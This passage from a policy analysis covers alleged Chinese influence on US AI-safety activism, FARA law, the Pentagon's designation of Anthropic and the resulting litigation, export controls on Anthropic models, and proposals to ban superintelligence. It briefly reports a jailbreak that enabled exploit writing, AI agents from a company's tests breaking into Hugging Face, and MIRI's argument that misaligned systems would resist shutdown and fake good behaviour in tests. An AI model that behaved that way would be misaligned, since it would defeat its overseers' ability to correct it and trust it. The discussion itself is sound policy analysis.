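Chinese state media do not reliably support American safety advocates. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Global Times criticised him, according to Republic World, and quoted Chinese experts who objected to treating AI as a national security contest between the United States and China. This criticism is difficult to reconcile with the claim that his appeal served Beijing, though a government can criticise someone in public and still be pleased with the result.

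### What the covert accounts did

The best evidence of covert interference comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published the same day as Cotton's letter. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The accounts' users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

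OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators seem to have belonged to a social-media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short English comments and comic strips about how data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They also asked ChatGPT to polish an internal report that described how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep spare accounts in case the platform closed some.

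The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that attacked American trade and technology policy. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated fake commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for, but it connected them to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale researchers use to rate influence operations. That category covers campaigns that stay on one platform and do not spread beyond their own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. None of the posts OpenAI describes called for rules against loss of control.

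OpenAI needs data centres and had been a target itself, so it had a reason to exaggerate the threat. This makes its finding of almost no reach more believable. But OpenAI can see only the operations that use its own models. It noted that Chinese operators usually rely on Chinese models that they run themselves, so OpenAI could easily have missed a larger campaign.

Such operations are worth taking seriously even when they fail. In 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, and later targeted two other companies that might have weakened China's hold on the market. OpenAI sees the same pattern in the campaign against its own reputation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) that data centres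 are a ripe topic for foreign interference. A cheap operation that finds no audience can try again with a better message. But the June findings do not support the claim that China created the opposition. OpenAI itself describes the operators as trying to exploit existing public concerns in a "legitimate debate".

### The $2 billion

The most widely repeated figure is the $2 billion that foreign donors are said to have put into the campaign. The Bitcoin Policy Institute took it from Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog group. It is the total that six charitable organisations with foreign ties gave to American advocacy groups of many kinds over several years. The Oak Foundation, set up by a British billionaire, gave more than $750 million of it to over 150 groups in about a decade. Two organisations founded by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave about $700 million. Much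 of this money went to climate campaigns and other causes unrelated to AI.

The same report contains a much smaller number. An energy group had counted 12 American organisations that actively oppose data centres and found that they had received a little over $39 million from foreign donors. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion:

39 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0195

Even $39 million overstates the spending on data centres, because it counts what the organisations received, not what they used for this purpose. The donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish.

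Lyman's clearest example of traceable funding is a grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of more than 230 that signed a letter in December 2025 asking for a national moratorium on data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days later, and Lyman treats the speed as a sign of coordination. It probably is, in the ordinary sense that campaigners, like industry groups, ask friendly politicians for bills and sometimes get them. The timing is not evidence either way on whether a foreign donor asked for the letter.

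Cotton's version is less careful than his source. He wrote of a network "led by" the Chinese Communist Party and then cited the $2 billion, so a reader would naturally assume the money was Chinese. Lyman tries to tie the Oak Foundation to China through its grants to make Chinese infrastructure projects abroad less polluting. But he leaves open whether state media, Singham's groups and the European donors coordinate, and says this is a question for tax officials, intelligence agencies and FARA enforcement.

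### The Singham network

The case against Singham's groups is stronger. Singham sold his software company, Thoughtworks, in 2017 and moved his business operations to Shanghai. He has since given about $278 million to six American non-profits, according to a Fox News review that the institute cites. His wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded the anti-war group CodePink, and his network has supplied about a quarter of CodePink's budget. Lynch and Jacobs (2026) reported for CBS News, in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*, that the group used to criticise China's human-rights record but later softened its position.

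Some of these groups do campaign against American AI. In January 2026 CodePink published an article against data centres that described the fight as one against a "new Cold War on China". Tricontinental, a research institute that Singham funds, has opposed American limits on chip exports since 2021, in language close to the Chinese government's.

A federal grand jury in Manhattan is investigating Singham. Lynch and Jacobs report that the inquiry began with possible FARA violations and widened into a tax case about how money moved through his non-profits. Schaper reports in *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation* that the Justice Department confirmed the investigation to the Daily Wire. Fox News (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who now leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, launched it as US attorney in Manhattan. The investigation became public at the end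 of June, and no charges have been made public.

Cotton wrote that various investigations had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". The phrase comes from a charge sheet that the Delhi police filed against NewsClick, an Indian news outlet with ties to Singham. A charge sheet contains police allegations, which no court had to agree with. The American grand jury may find stronger evidence. If it does, prosecutors will have shown that particular organisations hid their ties, but that would be very little evidence of foreign influence on a county meeting in Utah or a laboratory researcher who wants outside audits.

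### A claim its author withdrew

The most specific accusation collapsed within seven weeks. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, is backing a planned data centre in Utah that would cover about twice the area of Manhattan. On 11 May he said on Fox Business that his team had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government, meaning Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), he said his team had studied IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet.

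The non-profit replied that "the only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada". On 25 June O'Leary said on Instagram that he had no evidence that China or its Communist Party funded either group or three people connected with them (Fortune, 2026). Fox corrected the claim on each programme that had carried it and apologised.

The groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July. The plaintiffs say in their complaint (Alliance for a Better Utah, 2026) that they had barely been involved with the project when O'Leary accused them. They also argue that the corrections did not repair the damage, according to Courthouse News' *Kevin O'Leary, Fox News sued*. Fox says it will defend the case vigorously.

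### What the polls show

Opposition to data centres is far too broad for a handful of unread accounts to have caused it. In a Gallup survey that Hampton cites, 71 percent of Americans and 63 percent of Republicans opposed having one in their area. Ipsos found that fewer people, 57 percent, opposed one in their own community, perhaps because it asked the question differently. In the same poll, 64 percent opposed building AI data centres rapidly and 77 percent were concerned that they would raise electricity prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026). Sanders told the outlet that Cotton should talk to people in small Republican towns.

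In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for new ones fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026. Lyman cites this Washington Post poll as a sign of how well the campaign has worked. But Virginians also have the most experience of living near data centres, and the poll alone cannot show how much of the drop came from that experience and how much from the campaign.

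Polls showing that a cause is popular don't rule out foreign help, since a foreign government would sensibly pick a popular grievance, as the operators of Data Center Bandwagon did. The surveys are mainly evidence against Trump's suggestion that the backlash exists only because the United States leads in AI. They measure opinion about data centers and power bills, so neither side can use them to show what the public thinks about losing control of AI.

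### What makes someone a foreign agent

FARA requires people who do certain kinds of work for a foreign principal, including trying to influence American policy or public opinion, to register with the Justice Department and file public reports. It does not forbid such work. Three questions about the law matter most to a safety advocate.

1. Is there a foreign principal? The definition is wide enough to include a charity in Copenhagen or a private individual in Shanghai, even one who holds an American passport.
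2. Does the person act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of that principal? Mondaq's *FARA’s Future* quotes these words from the statute. A federal appeals court held in *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982) that a "request" lies somewhere between a command and a plea.
3. Does an exemption apply?

FARA has no general exemption for non-profits. One exemption covers people who engage only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic work, but a group loses it if it also tries to influence policy. Another covers activity that does not predominantly serve a foreign interest. An American group with a foreign donor could argue that its work mainly serves Americans, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the Justice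 Department plans to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, which may do little to help campaigners.

A separate criminal statute, Section 951, applies to people who act under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. It carries up to ten years in prison, twice FARA's maximum.

The case of Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, is a recent example of proven foreign direction. She pleaded guilty under Section 951 in May 2026. Her relationship with Beijing did not have to be inferred from her opinions, because she admitted in her plea agreement that, before her election, she had helped run a news site for Chinese Americans at the direction of Chinese officials. The site published material the officials wanted, including articles disputing reports of abuses against Uyghurs, without disclosing its source.

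### Three invented cases

The table applies the test to three situations that a campaigner might face. All are invented.

| Situation | Possible foreign principal | Acts at its order or request? | Must register under FARA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Danish foundation gives an American safety group $200,000 for its general work and no instructions | The foundation | No | No |
| A Chinese professor who advises his government accepts an American group's invitation to speak about loss of control | The Chinese government | No, if he speaks for himself | No |
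| An embassy official asks an American to lead a protest at a data centre, and supplies the date and the slogans | The embassy's government | Yes | Yes, the organiser must |

The safety group in the table needs no exemption, because accepting the foundation's money does not by itself mean acting under its direction. That could change if the foundation asked the group to lobby for a particular bill or wanted to approve its press releases. Even then, the group might avoid having to register by showing that its work did not mainly serve a foreign interest. Many real grants fall between these cases, since donors usually have preferences and grantees usually know them.

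The American hosts asked the professor to come, so they are not acting for China by inviting him. If his ministry had sent him with talking points, he might himself have to register or notify the attorney general under Section 951. The hosts would become agents only if they held the event at the ministry's request.

Someone who organised a protest at a foreign embassy's request would have to register under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), even if they took no money and agreed with the protest's message. Sincere belief would not be a defence to a charge of hiding the relationship. After registering, the organiser could lawfully hold the protest. People who only turned up to march would not be agents, because no foreign party had asked them to do anything. FARA's criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

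None of the published evidence about safety advocates resembles the embassy case. Sanders's panel resembles the professor's talk, and the European grants resemble the Danish grant unless someone produces evidence that they came with instructions. Singham's groups are harder to classify. Because Singham lives in Shanghai, he can himself be a foreign principal, so prosecutors might not need to prove that the Chinese government gave orders. It could be enough to prove that Singham gave them and that the groups did political work in his interest.

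### Why agreement is weak evidence

Many of the accusations rest on a similarity between what a group wants and what China is thought to want, but that similarity proves little. If 1,000 American groups opposed data centres and 10 of them secretly took instructions from abroad, all 1,000 would share the position that supposedly suits China, so the position would not help identify the 10.

Now suppose an investigator looks for something more telling, such as foreign donations or slogans that match those in Chinese state media. Say it turns up in 90 percent of the directed groups and 10 percent of the independent ones. The search then picks out 9 directed groups and 99 independent ones, and the chance that any group on the list is directed is

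9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 1/12

or about 8 percent. That is eight times the starting rate of 1 percent, which makes the list a reasonable place to begin an inquiry. It would still be wrong about 11 groups in every 12. Messages, contracts or payments tied to particular content would separate the groups far better, because independent groups seldom have them.

The reasoning from shared interests would also implicate people whom nobody considers foreign agents. China would benefit from buying more American AI chips, so by this reasoning the American officials who approve the sales would be Chinese agents.

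Politicians can honestly argue that a bill would help China without accusing its supporters of working for Beijing. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the data-centre moratorium "idiocy" that would give China an edge, and his colleague John Fetterman called it "China First". Both were criticising the bill's effects, which its supporters can dispute. An accusation of working for Beijing is harder to answer because it requires proving a negative.

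### Covert influence and lawful speech

A government that ignored covert foreign campaigns would be failing at its job. If voters knew that a comment about their electricity bill came from a contractor for a Chinese province, many of them would discount it, and they are entitled to know. Lyman proposes a law that would make American advocacy groups disclose their foreign funding. If it applied to every group, whatever its view of AI, it would give people that information without calling anyone a traitor. (It would also have costs, since some donors have lawful reasons to stay private.)

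The administration's own record on covert influence is mixed. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated such operations. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only over conduct similar to traditional espionage, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* (2026). That September Trump directed terrorism investigators to pursue FARA charges against non-profits and certain individuals suspected of supporting "domestic terrorism", a category that officials can stretch to cover political opponents.

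In May 2026 an official White House account also taunted the journalist Tim Miller by suggesting that he should register as a foreign agent after he shared a paraphrase of an Iranian television report. Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War Make You a Foreign* (2026) calls the legal basis extremely tenuous, since commenting on a public broadcast is not acting at anyone's request. It adds that the registration law's vagueness makes it useful for frightening people whom prosecutors could never convict.

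The US government made a similar claim about earlier campaigners who thought nuclear weapons might destroy humanity. In 1950 the writer W. E. B. Du Bois and other activists founded the Peace Information Center, which circulated an international petition to ban the weapons and gathered more than 2.5 million American signatures. The Justice Department regarded the petition as part of a Soviet propaganda effort and demanded that the group register under FARA. The organisers replied that they were Americans and answered to nobody abroad.

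A grand jury indicted the group and five of its officers, who faced up to five years in prison. In November 1951 the judge threw the case out for lack of evidence. The ruling came too late to matter much to the organisation, which had closed within months of its founding, as Mondaq's *A Look Back* recounts. Moscow did favour the petition, but the government could not show that Du Bois was Moscow's agent. Congress narrowed the law in 1966 to require a clearer relationship between agent and principal, so the same prosecution would be harder today, though an inquiry can do much of the same damage without a conviction.

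Prosecutors have brought other foreign-agent cases since the September notice, but the two described here do not concern criticism of AI. In November they announced charges against a Russian man accused of spying on employees of a Silicon Valley defence company, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026). On 1 December they announced the indictment of a Chinese citizen accused of gathering information from current and former officials for Chinese intelligence, according to STL.News' *Foreign Agent Indictment Filed Against Chinese Citizen* (2026).

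Accounts of the notice give no example of a safety advocate who stopped speaking, lost a grant or faced an inquiry because of it. This is weak reassurance, because people who decide to keep quiet rarely announce it. The most likely effects are small, such as a group turning down a foreign donation or leaving a Chinese scientist off a panel. The department advises anyone unsure about registering to consult a lawyer or request an advisory opinion, which is easy for a large laboratory but expensive for a group of volunteers.

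## The use of national-security powers against Anthropic

The federal government used national-security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Neither action relied on a law written for AI, which is relevant to the objection that binding rules would give the state dangerous power over the technology.

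### How a contract dispute became a security finding

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person's decision.

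In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

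On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens security, which limits government use of its products. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

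Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal".

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts because one of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

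### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

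Lin relied on the timing and on the officials' own words. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the danger had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

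Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no warning and no chance to reply. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

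The designation also failed under Section 3252, the statute at issue in California. The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would be inadequate. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

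The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed. But writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A month later, two appeals judges took a similar view.

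### The appeals court's majority and dissent

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act is worded more broadly than Section 3252 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt its use.

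Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation because it determines how the product works. Anthropic argued that Congress had malicious conduct in mind. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that the act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive. Katsas granted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to the conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

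The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for advocating AI regulation. It held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. The refusal plainly started the conflict, but Michael's memo is easier to reconcile with Lin's account because it lists the company's dealings with the press among its reasons.

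The judges also disagreed about the facts. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and to a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

Lin's findings make this evidence look weak. The refusals she examined happened at a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other case, an Anthropic executive asked a question about the operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. A commander may still reasonably object to depending on a system whose maker can train it to refuse orders. That is a good reason to change suppliers,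 but a much weaker reason to call the supplier a threat to national security.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In her view, a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

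Her concern applies to every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas. On the majority's reading, all of them manipulate their products. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but judges usually defer to such findings. The ruling could also subject developers to conflicting demands if a safety law required them to keep the ability to shut down their models wherever they run, since Michael's memo treated that ability as the danger.

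### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the act's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026) supports the first point in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

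The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may let agencies use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

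The full D.C. Circuit has overturned its panels' rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to rehear this case too. By 20 November, it had not decided whether to do so. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government "only had to win once". Until the full court decides, contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, despite Lin's ruling.

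### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department used a different power on 12 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was the public version of the model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, which Anthropic offered to a limited group of organisations, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026).

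A warning from another American company to senior officials reportedly prompted the action. Researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mondaq calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item or access to a model as an export. A US official confirmed the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the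 first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. It disputed the grounds for the order, saying the government had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Without a detailed written explanation, outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

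A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. It then complained that the order did not follow principles of fair and fact-based regulation. These positions are compatible, since a company can want a power to exist and still object to its use without clear rules. But critics of regulation could fairly ask why Anthropic expected officials to use a new power more carefully than the ones they already had.

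### What the case means for licensing

Many opponents of binding rules would conclude from this that officials who punish a company for its safety terms should not also decide which models it may release. The designation threatened Anthropic's government and defence business, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. If it lost a licence, it could lose every customer. A developer that needed approval for each new model would also have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the licensing official.

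That pressure could affect expert debate as well as the products companies sell. In the California case, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. The Justice Department's FARA notice raised the same concern for campaigners.

Supporters of a licensing law can reply that officials already use great power over AI developers at their own discretion. They can argue that a statute with published criteria, advance notice and a right of appeal would give judges clear standards for reviewing officials' decisions. The table compares the two powers used against Anthropic with what such a law could provide.

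| | Designation under the 2018 act | June export order | A carefully written licensing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A broad definition of risk, with no standard for AI models | General security grounds, with no standard for AI models | Specific tests and limits for catastrophic risks |
| Notice | Before the decision, unless the secretary declares it urgent | None; the order took effect at once | Written reasons and time to reply, except in a short emergency |
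| Appeal | To the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Limited, because the export-control act exempts such orders from the usual law on court review | To a court that examines the evidence quickly |

The designation suggests that these three protections are not enough, because the 2018 act already had them all. Its definition was so broad that it covered safety training. Hegseth declared the matter urgent, which let him act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. According to the petition for rehearing, the majority excused procedural shortfalls because a hearing beforehand "would not have affected" his decision. That reasoning weakens a notice rule most in the cases where a company most needs it, when an official has already made up his mind.

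The wording of the criteria mattered more. Hegseth designated the same company under both statutes on the same day, and the narrower definition in one of them, limited to an "adversary", helped Anthropic win in California. The comparison is imperfect because different judges heard the cases, and Lin would have ruled for Anthropic on free-speech grounds anyway. But the D.C. Circuit majority used the difference in wording to explain why the two rulings could coexist. A licensing law that let officials refuse any model "contrary to national security" would therefore protect developers very little, and far less than one that listed the dangerous capabilities, set the tests and prohibited officials from considering a company's opinions.

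An appeal also has to be fast. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to do so in April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's final ruling came almost seven months after the designation. If a licensing appeal took that long, rivals might overtake the developer's model before it won.

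A new law would limit officials only if Congress also narrowed their existing powers. Otherwise, an official who lost a licensing case could still send the company an export-control letter. Congress could require new evidence before anyone used another power to block a licensed model, and it could specify that openly disclosed safety restrictions are not a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. Some emergency power would probably remain whatever Congress wrote, as it does in the EU's rules.

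The fear of state power is a strong objection to giving broad licensing powers to officials who answer directly to the president. It applies much less to incident reports, published safety frameworks and independent audits, because these do not by themselves let an official halt a product.

### Safety advocates and the language of security

People who want AI rules, including the campaign group Humans First, also make national-security arguments. Amodei's warning that badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet is partly a security argument. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing in part that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

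This approach can persuade officials who dismiss other warnings. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, yet his Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within days of its release because of a warning about hacking. Security agencies also have money, legal powers and staff who can handle secret information, which the government's small AI testing centre mostly lacks. Politicians who dislike regulation may still support protection against sabotage or theft.

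This approach tends not to involve publishing the government's case. In June, even the company under restriction said it had received no detailed written case against it. The approach can also weaken congressional oversight. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth's six identical letters to the committees contained no such discussion.

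Security powers are also usually aimed at an adversary, but people can lose control of an AI system without one. The June order depended on users' nationality, so an American could lawfully have kept using a version with the same weakness. Checking nationality would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face either, because they came from an American company's own tests. In the Pentagon dispute, the government even used security arguments against a safety measure. Anthropic had restricted Claude's use in autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was too unreliable to control them, and the Pentagon treated those restrictions as the risk.

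Advocates could ask the government to publish the standard it applied, an outline of its reasons and the date an emergency order would expire. Some details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, would still have to stay secret.

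## Bills to ban superintelligence and Britain's changing response

Most of the rules proposed for frontier AI would let companies keep building more capable models if they met certain conditions. Two bills from September 2026 would ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one in the House of Commons, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the other in Congress. Neither is close to becoming law. The British government refused to support Sobel's bill. By the end of November, however, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was warning that AI could advance beyond human control and asking other countries to agree on guardrails, though British law on AI developers had not changed.

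### The case for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, makes the most absolute case. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers cannot yet prevent misalignment, and that a misaligned system far more capable than people would seek resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. They argue that it would also gain by behaving well until it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour in tests would prove little, and humanity would get only one attempt at alignment.

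Each of these steps can be disputed, but the case for a ban does not depend on all of them being certain. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were only 10 percent. It proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades.

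ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly with politicians, puts more weight on national security. According to California Insider, its head, Andrea Miotti, wants countries to forbid AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". He presents this as a matter of sovereignty, since a government that cannot stop a system no longer fully controls its own territory. An earlier ControlAI brief for Britain made a milder proposal, under which a regulator would license frontier developers in three tiers and forbid only certain abilities, such as unauthorised self-copying.

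People who want a slowdown and people who want a ban often agree about the danger but disagree about how quickly research reduces it. Nobody has measured that rate, but an example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. If each year of safety research halved the risk, a two-year delay would bring it down to about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.5²). If each year cut it by only a tenth, two years would leave it at about 20 percent (0.25 × 0.9²), and reaching 6 percent would take about 13 years. Dario Amodei, who thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, is closer to the first view, and MIRI is closer to the second.

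Another difference is that development resumes automatically when a fixed delay ends, but under a ban it resumes only if legislators decide to allow it.

### What Sobel's bill would forbid

Sobel presented his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and had already published a full text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition in that text is almost identical to the one that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes from Sobel's version.

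The draft defines superintelligence as a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is, so the draft would ban a narrow hacking system that could paralyse the police but allow a system that outperformed every living scientist if it could not defeat the authorities.

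Because such a system does not exist yet, most of the draft concerns "precursors", of which it has three kinds.

- Resources. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power and could add other inputs. Designated suppliers would record who their customers were, how much they used and for what purpose.
- Skills. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it with no meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering training data.
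- Accelerants. The one named is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

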